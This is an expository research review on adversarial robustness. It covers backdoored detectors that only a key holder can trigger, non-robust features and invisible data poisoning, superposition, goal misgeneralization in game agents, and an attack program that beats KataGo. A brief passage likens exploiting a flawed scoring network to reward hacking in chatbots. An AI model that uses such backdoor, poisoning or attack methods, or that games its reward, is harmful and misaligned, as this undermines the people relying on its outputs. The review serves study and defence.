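A guarantee that holds under one of these assumptions can fail completely under another. Running the test from Theorem 1 on a detector with the signature backdoor will give the same estimated gap as running it on the detector without the backdoor, because none of the 70,120 examples will contain a valid signature. The theorem remains true, since the backdoor adds almost nothing to the average risk, but it offers no protection against the person with the key.

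The same applies to a thief who can choose the requirement. The gap of 0.05 is an average over beaches and pastures, but he will always lead the cows to the beach, where the detector errs 55% of the time.

The proofs also differ on whether anyone can find the damaging input. Shafahi and colleagues prove only that such inputs exist. In the backdoored counterpart of the robust classifier, every input has a damaging neighbour, which the key holder can find with a single calculation but which nobody else can find efficiently.

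## Experiments on which features image classifiers use

Accurate classifiers are fragile on the task that Tsipras and colleagues invented because it contains hundreds of weak features that a small shift can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether photographs also contain such features by changing the photographs that a classifier learns from while keeping the training method the same.

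In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers fail on adversarial examples because they use real patterns in the data that predict the label well but that people can't see. Researchers had previously tended to treat these examples as aberrations caused by high-dimensional geometry or by chance patterns in the training data, which implied that better training might remove them. The paper shifted the debate from flaws in the classifier to the content of the data.

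### Useful features and robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, whether or not a network uses it. They scale it to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With a label $y$ of +1 for "cow" and −1 for "no cow", a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0$$

and robust if it still points to the right label, on average, after the most damaging allowed change:

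$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

In the task by Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature and the weak ones all predict the label, but only the strong feature still does so after an adversary makes small changes to the input. Ilyas and colleagues call features like the weak ones non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, just as it did not distinguish between cow shape and grass.

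A small change to an image can reverse a feature because some features vary much less than others across the data. Suppose overall brightness has a standard deviation of 10 units across photos and a faint stripe pattern has one of 0.1. A shift of 0.5 is negligible for brightness but is five standard deviations for the stripes, so a classifier fitted to the data will react much more to the shift in the stripes. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this for two bell-shaped clouds of points. For a given total spread, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction.

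### A training set without the brittle patterns

Ilyas et al. (2019) ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, whose photos fall into ten classes. They first trained a network adversarially and treated the features it used as the robust ones. For each training photo, such as one of a frog, they recorded the activations of the network's last hidden layer, since the final scores depend only on these. Then they picked another training photo at random, perhaps of a ship, and changed its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same activations as the frog. They added the altered photo to a new training set with the label "frog".

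Anything the network does not use should stay roughly as it was in the ship photo. Because that photo was chosen at random, what remains of it does not help to predict the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built another set in the same way from an ordinary network. They trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method and tested them on unaltered photos and under attack. They measured an attack by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to a photo's 3,072 values. A length of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.9% of its range.

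| Training photos | Training method | Accuracy on real photos | Under attacks of length 0.25 | Under attacks of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the photos, and not the training method, raised robust accuracy from under 5% to 48% at the smaller attack size, which is good evidence that the photos caused the gain. The gain persisted under attacks of up to 2,500 steps. Other network designs gave the same results, so the new networks could not simply have copied the old network's weights from the pictures.

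Adversarial training still works much better, partly because the rebuilt pictures differ from real photos. On new pictures rebuilt in the same way, the network's accuracy under attack was 62.49% instead of 48%.

### A training set with wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues' other training set contains photos that look unaltered but mislabelled to a person. They trained an ordinary network, altered each training photo by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 until the network put it in a chosen wrong class, and changed the label to match. In one version they picked the wrong class at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog".

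On real, correctly labelled test photos, new networks trained on these sets reached 63.3% accuracy with random classes and 43.7% with the next-class rule, compared with 10% for guessing. On a set of larger photos in nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for training on the original photos and labels.

The next-class result is stronger evidence, because the visible content in that set predicts the label perfectly. A network that learned the visible rule would call every real bird a cat and score zero. The trained network instead gave real photos their true label 43.7% of the time and the next class only 16.2% of the time. So the invisible changes must contain patterns that are also in real cat photos, and the network relied on them more than on the visible animal. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the changes using an adversarially trained network, which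 uses few such patterns, the figures were 5.8% for the true label and 65.5% for the next class.

They conclude that no explanation of a network's decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on such patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people miss the patterns because their vision is not sharp enough or because they cannot grasp fine detail spread across a whole image. It also raises the question of whether such features are real aspects of the world.

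### Why one attack fools several networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design and different training photos, so attackers can practise on a network of their own. This would be surprising if adversarial examples were just bugs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, compares networks to hastily written programs, which would be unlikely to share the same bug.

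If the patterns are in the data, two networks trained on similar photos will learn similar non-robust features, and a change that reverses those features will mislead both. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class set, which they had made with a ResNet-50 network, and measured each design's accuracy on real photos. They also measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The designs that were more accurate after training on the next-class set were also fooled more often. This correlation covers only five points, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

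### What the replies changed

The journal *Distill* invited comments on the paper and published six of them with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that no attempt to do so failed. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who were sceptical at first, both independently rebuilt the wrong-label experiments.

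In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a problem with the random labels. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an allowed change can move it by 0.1. Random relabelling makes the feature useless, but the change then moves it 0.1 towards the new label, and a network can learn from that shift. Goh trained a simple linear classifier on ten robust features of this set, and it classified 23.5% of real photos correctly. Some of the 63.3% accuracy therefore probably has nothing to do with invisible patterns. In the next-class set, a shift of 0.1 cannot outweigh a robust feature that still has its original value of 1 or −1, which matches the wrong label. The same test on that set gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% accuracy is the more reliable figure.

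*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) shows that a network can learn to classify photos from unaltered photos that are all mislabelled. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label the 50,000 training photos, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these mistakes reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test photos. Wallace also used a network that reads handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the labelled clothes read real digits with 91.04% accuracy. He concluded that the wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a case of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another.

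Whether this is a rival explanation depends on what the new network copies. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replies that copying features is their own hypothesis, and that the new network would do badly on real photos if the features it copied were useless there. They cite an experiment by Nakkiran in which the labels also match a network's output, but the new network learns nothing about the true classes.

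In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for image changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for the usual attack. He then used them to build a training set in which each changed photo was labelled as the next class. A new network trained on this set learned to predict the next class from the visible object, giving real photos the next class in 75.9% of cases and their true label in 2.5%. Adversarial examples can therefore also come from bugs peculiar to one network, and these rarely transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features.

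The preference for invisible patterns also depends on the attack. Nakkiran's own run with the usual attack, which limited how much each pixel value could change, gave 23.7% for the true class and 40.4% for the next class.

Nakkiran also constructed a case in which the data have no brittle patterns by any reasonable definition. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10% are mislabelled. A simple linear classifier withstands a change of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all of its 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones, failed on almost every picture after a change of 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data left the network robust. Nakkiran also objects that every data source has non-robust features as they are defined, because for any robust feature, someone can write down a function that agrees with it on all real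 photos but differs on slightly altered ones.

The original team accepts that some adversarial examples are bugs and that the data are not the only cause. Superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, may be another. The next-class result still provides good support for a narrower claim, that fixing bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as networks also rely on brittle but predictive patterns.

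Nakkiran noticed that, by the same logic, an attacker who can invisibly alter every training photo can make the trained network confuse classes in a pattern of the attacker's choosing, even if all the labels stay correct. From the published figures, Nakkiran inferred that the network would give the shifted label 43.7% of the time. A person checking the labels could not spot this data poisoning.

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer's comment is closer to the view of AI safety researchers. They regard non-robust features as one case of networks relying on superficial correlations, which is the usual explanation for why networks fail on unfamiliar data. The cow detector's reliance on grass would be another case. The original team agrees that small pixel changes are only a small part of what a network should withstand.

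### Everything a network calls a cat

Instead of asking which patterns in a photo a network uses, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ask which inputs of any sort it would call a cat. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that it assigns to the class with high confidence, usually above 90%:

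$$M_c = \{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and $D$ is the number of values in the picture, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Nobody can list this set, so Salvatore and colleagues draw samples from it:

1. Fill a picture with random values between 0 and 1, which looks like static on an old television.
2. Move all the values a small step in the direction that raises the probability of "cat".
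3. Reset any value below 0 or above 1 to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability passes 90%, and keep the picture.

They then count the directions in which the samples vary, using the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary in five directions, with variance 2 in each, the ratio is 100/20 = 5. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction dominates.

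For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no robustness, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural photos of a class. A different estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photos. A standard network for larger photos filled over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while the photos filled about 20. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. Nearly all the samples look like noise to a person.

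Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy had manifolds of lower dimension. The most robust networks had manifolds of about 250 dimensions, which is still 25 times the dimension for photos. In one of these networks, samples from the horse, dog and deer manifolds, which have dimensions of 140, 133 and 80, are recognisable as animals.

### Why a large set should be close to everything

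A fly in a room is usually nearer to a large sheet of paper than to a taut wire, because it can reach the sheet by moving in a single direction. Salvatore and colleagues turn this into a formula. They model the manifold as a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and a typical radius $R$, and place its centre at random in the space of pictures. The expected squared distance from a random picture $x$ to this ellipsoid is about

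$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\; \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2$$

The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. The nearest point on the ellipsoid can match the picture in the $d$ directions in which the ellipsoid extends, so only the other $D-d$ directions add to the squared distance. With a radius of 19, the squared distance is about 510 for 10 dimensions and 179 for 2,000. In the simulation, it fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grew to all 3,072 dimensions.

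The argument explains the direction of the effect but not its size. These attacks may change each value by 8/255, about 3% of its range, so the squared length of the change is at most about 3. Even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is much farther away. The dimension also doesn't determine how large the set is. A tiny ball has all 3,072 dimensions, but the formula with $R$ near 0 puts it 512 away, as far as any random point. Measured distances for real networks were about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero as the dimension grew.

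The close correlation between dimension and distance is also less informative than it looks. Pure static varies equally in every direction, so a million pictures of it would score about 3,063 on the participation ratio. The standard network's score of 3,060 therefore probably means that the procedure barely had to change the static before the network classified it as a cat. That is a remarkable fact about the network, but it means that dimension and distance measure the same thing.

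The fixed threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to photos they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often exceed 95%. A 90% cut-off is therefore much stricter for the robust networks and could shrink their manifolds by itself.

Most importantly, Salvatore and colleagues did not train a network to have a low-dimensional manifold and then check whether it became robust. They compared finished networks that differed in many ways, whereas Ilyas and colleagues intervened on the training data. Adversarial training might well produce both the robustness and the lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks that hide their gradients, and their sampling failed for two combinations of network and class. The claim that robustness *requires* a lower dimension is a hypothesis that fits the data so far.

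### How far networks are from human vision

The 18 networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks against AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks. Like any score based on attacks, these are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. The scores that Salvatore and colleagues give include 43.21% and 60.04% for two networks from 2020, and the highest is 71.07%, for a network from 2023. Attacks that change each value by at most 3% still defeat that network on almost three photos in ten. Leading entries have gained from training on large numbers of synthetic images, which fits the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness takes more examples.

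Salvatore and colleagues say that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, but they give no measurements for this comparison. They then make a weaker and safer claim, that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. An attacker calculates a change from the network's own loss. Nobody can do this for a person, so people have only been tested on changes designed for something else. Such changes can fail even against a network that is no more robust than the one they were made for. Nakkiran's changes fooled a new network of this kind only 0.8% of the time.

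The study's figures for natural images have a similar weakness. They cover only the variety among photos of cats, but a person would also recognise a cat in a line drawing or through static.

### Is this a warm-up for alignment?

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem" for alignment. They argue that both problems require good behaviour on exponentially many inputs, and that alignment may be harder.

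The comparison works best when one model is trained on another's scores. Developers can train a network to score a chatbot's answers as people would, then train the chatbot to score higher. The sampling procedure similarly changes an image to raise a cat classifier's score, and it ends with static that the classifier rates as a cat with 90% confidence. Training a chatbot hard enough against a flawed scoring network could likewise end in reward hacking, even with no attacker involved.

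Developers of image classifiers always know the right label to train on, because everyone agrees that a slightly altered image of a frog still shows a frog. Alignment researchers lack this advantage because it is often unclear what people want from a powerful system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this by leaving open how to choose the requirements.

A lower dimension would not necessarily help with unfamiliar situations either. If the cow detector's manifold shrank until it matched the farm's own photos, it would contain cows on pasture but exclude the cow on the beach. The evidence so far covers only images. Salvatore and colleagues expect something similar in language models, where very many strings of gibberish probably lead to any given next word, but leave that experiment to others.

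## Experiments on networks that store more features than they have dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to brittle patterns in the training data. Another explanation, from interpretability research, is that networks are vulnerable because of how they store features. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network encode.

A layer has room for only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has activations, which is often too few. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model that uses a layer of 4,096 activations to choose among more than 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). A network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This usually works because features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any given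 input. A photo of a cow rarely also contains a trumpet and a ferry, so it hardly matters if their directions overlap with the cow's.

### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a later layer measures how strongly "cow shape" is present by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding up the products. If every direction has length 1, the readout for feature $j$ is

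$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the true strength of the feature. The sum is interference, the contribution of other features whose directions overlap with $v_j$.

Suppose 1,000 features that have nothing to do with cows each overlap the cow direction by 0.05, half of them positively and half negatively. Overlaps of about this size arise when 1,001 directions are spread evenly through 286 dimensions. An ordinary photo might contain 20 of these features at strength 1. Their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.2 in either direction, so the network can learn to ignore any readout below, say, 0.5. An attacker instead raises every feature with a positive overlap by 0.05 and lowers every feature with a negative overlap by 0.05. Each nudge shifts the readout by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so all 1,000 together shift it by 2.5, compared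 with 1 for a real cow shape of strength 1. The same nudges with random signs would typically shift it by about 0.08.

The calculation assumes a linear readout and an attacker who can move each feature independently. In a photo, the attacker changes pixels, each of which affects many features, so some combinations of feature changes may be impossible. The attacker may also be unable to lower a feature that is already absent. If the attacker can only raise features, half of the nudges are unavailable and the shift is 1.25, which is still more than 1.

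Working through the overlaps gives an attacker a huge advantage if each feature has its own small limit, but only a moderate one if the limit applies to the total length of the change. The 1,000 nudges have a total length of 1.58, and a change of that length to the cow feature alone would shift the readout by 1.58.

### Controlling superposition in toy networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, measured the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list of numbers, each standing for one feature, and most of them are zero. The network compresses the list into a shorter one and then tries to reconstruct the original:

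$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a negative $b$ acts as a threshold that removes small interference. Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, so researchers can calculate how much any two features overlap. The network stores more features when they are sparser. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to speculate about how much of this carries over to adversarial examples in practice.

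In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) went further and argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They begin with theory, listing six known facts that superposition could explain. For instance, adversarial changes would look like noise because they nudge many unrelated features that overlap with the target. This theoretical argument is the weakest of their four lines of evidence because they fitted the explanation to facts that were already known.

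For further evidence, they intervened on superposition by training 30 toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 activations, varying how often each feature was present from every input to one in ten. Networks trained on sparser features stored more of them and were damaged more by an attack whose length was 10% of the average input's. Vulnerability dipped, however, where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Such a pair can share a dimension with little interference, because raising one feature makes the other's readout negative, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

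Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so this experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis think the change in data should work against the trend they found. Their second experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks trained on equally sparse data, with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, the network trained without it had about twice as much interference as the one trained with it.

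The robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the number of stored features cannot fully explain their robustness. Gorton and Lewis suspect that how the features overlap also matters.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested the pattern of overlaps directly. In their artificial task, the input has one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer activations than there are classes. Because anyone can recompute the correct class after a change to the input, an attack counts only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

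They proved which change of a given length does most to favour class $k$ over class $j$:

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Here $W_e$ contains the directions the network uses to represent its inputs, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions it uses to read out the two classes. Each input number should change according to how its direction aligns with the difference between $w_j$ and $w_k$.

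Suppose a network represents three classes in a plane. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and class 3 lies between them at (0.71, 0.71). To change the network's answer from class 1 to class 2, an attacker lowers the evidence for class 1, raises the evidence for class 2 by the same amount, and leaves class 3 alone. If class 3 points to (0.71, −0.71) instead, the most effective single change is to lower the evidence for class 3, even though that class is neither the old answer nor the new one. The two networks differ only in which directions overlap.

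Attacks that a computer found by following the loss, without using the formula, closely matched the predicted ones. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. With as many dimensions as classes, the network stored each class at right angles to the rest, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Accuracy under attack fell as the crowding increased:

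| Width of the layer | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The overlaps also determined whether an attack on one network fooled another. When the inputs for different classes varied independently, networks that started from different random weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes in a fixed circular order tended to appear together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Rotating the whole arrangement does not affect transfer, because the overlaps stay the same.

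### Brittle patterns or crowded storage?

Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature's robustness as depending on the data and the allowed changes, not on any particular network. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and brittle in one where it overlaps with them.

The two explanations are compatible. In the task by Tsipras and colleagues, a linear classifier fails under attack because it relies on weak features, even though it has no hidden layer where features could overlap. In the task by Stevinson and colleagues, overlap alone creates the vulnerability, which disappears when the network has enough dimensions. Superposition is therefore sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, as Stevinson and colleagues say. They also link the two explanations, since correlations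 in the data shape the overlaps and so determine which attacks several networks share.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the toy network of Gorton and Lewis and counted a feature as dropped if its column in $W$ had almost no length. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones. The dropped features had more harmful interference than the remaining ones, which tended to form opposite pairs. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding the features that interfere most.

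However, Elimadi measured the interference after training, when the weights of the dropped features were close to zero. The direction of such a small column may not reflect its direction before the feature was dropped, so its large overlap with other features could be a result of dropping the feature rather than the cause. He also compared adversarial and ordinary training only at levels of sparsity where adversarial training consistently drops more features.

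To connect the result to non-robust features, he multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and treated those 70 as non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity. The ordinary network kept all 100 at two of those levels.

The match is perfect, but the data made it almost inevitable. An attack could be up to 10% as long as the average input, whose length comes almost entirely from the strong features. When each feature is present a fifth of the time, the attack can have a length of about 1.3, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker can therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and the network loses very little by ignoring it. The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove features that an attack easily overwhelms. Elimadi describes his version of non-robust features as an approximation, because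 the toy network reconstructs its input and has no labels to predict.

### Networks trained on photographs

No one can list the true features of a network trained on photographs, so researchers estimate superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a much longer learned list. Poor reconstruction may mean that the first network stores many overlapping features.

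For their fourth line of evidence, Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had undergone adversarial training against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features, autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. They could not test whether changing superposition changes robustness, because they had no way to change superposition in a real network.

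They also found that a strong attack increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attacks nudge many features at once. In earlier stages, the number rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4. However, any unfamiliar input might have a similar effect. Some details of the write-up call for caution too, such as its description of layers with up to 2,048 channels, when a ResNet18 ends with 512.

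A different measurement gave a more complicated result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, computed each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and counted the effective features as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4, but if one has a 97% share and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, $F$, by the number of units in the layer gives the degree of superposition. In toy networks, where the right answer is known, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values.

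Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can either increase or reduce superposition. If superposition causes vulnerability, the training should always reduce it. The number of effective features up to doubled on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

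Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity and has to prune them if it doesn't. That would fit the results of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to represent 100 features with 20 activations or learn ImageNet, a much harder collection of photos than CIFAR-10. But the measure depends on how well the autoencoder works, and several patterns remain unexplained. At a minimum, robustness does not always require less superposition.

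Stevinson and colleagues did control one part of a photo classifier. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores, so that the directions of the classes had to overlap. They then measured how well these overlaps predicted which other classes an attack would push up or down as a side effect. The attacks on CIFAR-10 photos could change each pixel value by 2/255, about 0.8% of its range:

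| Width of the layer (for ten classes) | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps clearly shape the attacks when the final layer is narrow. With the widest layer, there was little overlap between classes, but the classifier was almost as easy to fool as with the narrowest. Stevinson and colleagues interpret the steady values in the last column as a sign that low capacity is not the only cause of vulnerability. The vulnerability may come from overlaps in earlier layers or from brittle patterns in the photos, and this experiment cannot distinguish between them.

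The evidence for the explanation of transfer also comes mainly from the artificial task. Photo classifiers trained from scratch learned similar overlaps from run to run. But when the team started from a network already trained on millions of photos, the classes were evenly spaced and in a different order each time.

### Evidence from language models

Bereska and colleagues found many more effective features than units in an early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. This suggests that language models use superposition, but doesn't indicate whether superposition makes them vulnerable.

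Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tested whether overlap between features affects behaviour in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They chose pairs of autoencoder features whose descriptions had unrelated meanings but whose directions overlapped. Adding one feature's direction to the activations shifted the predicted next words towards the other's topic, and larger overlaps produced larger shifts. The readout formula predicts this, so a linear readout seems a reasonable approximation in these two models. However, the experiment moved one feature at a time and did not test the combined effect of many small changes.

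A second method, which followed the gradients of words that strongly activate the overlapping feature, had about ten times the effect. But with this method the size of the overlap made little difference, so interference may not explain the results.

Gong and colleagues then tested larger models by adding text before a prompt. They chose text that activated features overlapping with the target topic in both small models. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, place names appeared among the 30 most likely next words in 28.2% of cases with this text, compared with 24.5% for random text and 37.2% for text that activated the place feature itself. For science words in Gemma 2, a Google model, the rates were nearly equal, at 20.4% for overlapping text and 20.2% for random text. Several other topics also showed no clear effect. These gains are small and uneven, although Gong and colleagues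 describe the transfer as reliable.

Some of the "unrelated" pairs may also be related. When another language model had to choose which of two pairs was more closely related, it picked the one with the larger overlap 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One overlapping pair is Beethoven and frustration, perhaps because texts about him often mention his deafness. An overlap like that could reflect a real association in the training text rather than a shortage of dimensions.

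These experiments measure shifts in the next word, which fall far short of a jailbreak. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that interference still matters in the largest models, because the number of features worth storing grows with the number of dimensions, but they leave testing this to future work.

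## Experiments on game-playing agents outside their training conditions

A game-playing agent makes hundreds of moves, each of which changes the situation it faces next, whereas an image classifier gives one answer per photo. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the game returns a numerical reward and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent may stop acting sensibly, or it may stay skilful but go to the wrong place.

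### A coin that moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a huge number of different ones.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going to the end therefore earned the same reward, just as cows and grass appeared together in the farm photos. When the researchers put the coin at random places in new levels, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

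In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved, and their agent collected it in 59.13% of them. This figure overstates the agent's ability to seek the coin, because a character running to the right often bumps into it by accident. A script that only moved right and sometimes jumped collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also found that an agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

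More varied training helped a great deal in the coin game, but less in a maze game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to pursue it in the test. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level, and their agents learned to cope with coins anywhere. In the maze game, the agent had to find cheese that originally always lay in the top right corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at varying points in a region around that corner, the agent kept using the location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

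Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that failed without being designed to. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, a partner who knew the order often went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed that one too and collected repeated penalties, although it received its past rewards as an input. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence and did much less damage.

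### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

The wrong guide was designed to be unhelpful, but nobody had searched for the most damaging partner, as a second line of work does. In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, and it had learned by playing against itself. One might expect this training to make it robust, since each side is trying to beat the other.

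In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves and started against early, weaker versions of KataGo. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, where KataGo plays its network's first choice without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to end the game early, when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. A rule against early passing stopped this completely, so the team repeated the attack on the repaired program.

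The second attacker found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't lower that estimate until one move before the capture.

With 4,096 visits (roughly, positions examined before each move), KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At a million visits the attacker won 82% of 50 games, and at ten million it won 72%. Examining more positions therefore helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

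The attacker is a poor Go player by ordinary standards. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice grade. A novice on the research team also beat it. These games may understate its strength a little, because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo.

People can use the strategy too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 against the strongest bot on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other players have since reproduced the strategy against KataGo and several other programs.

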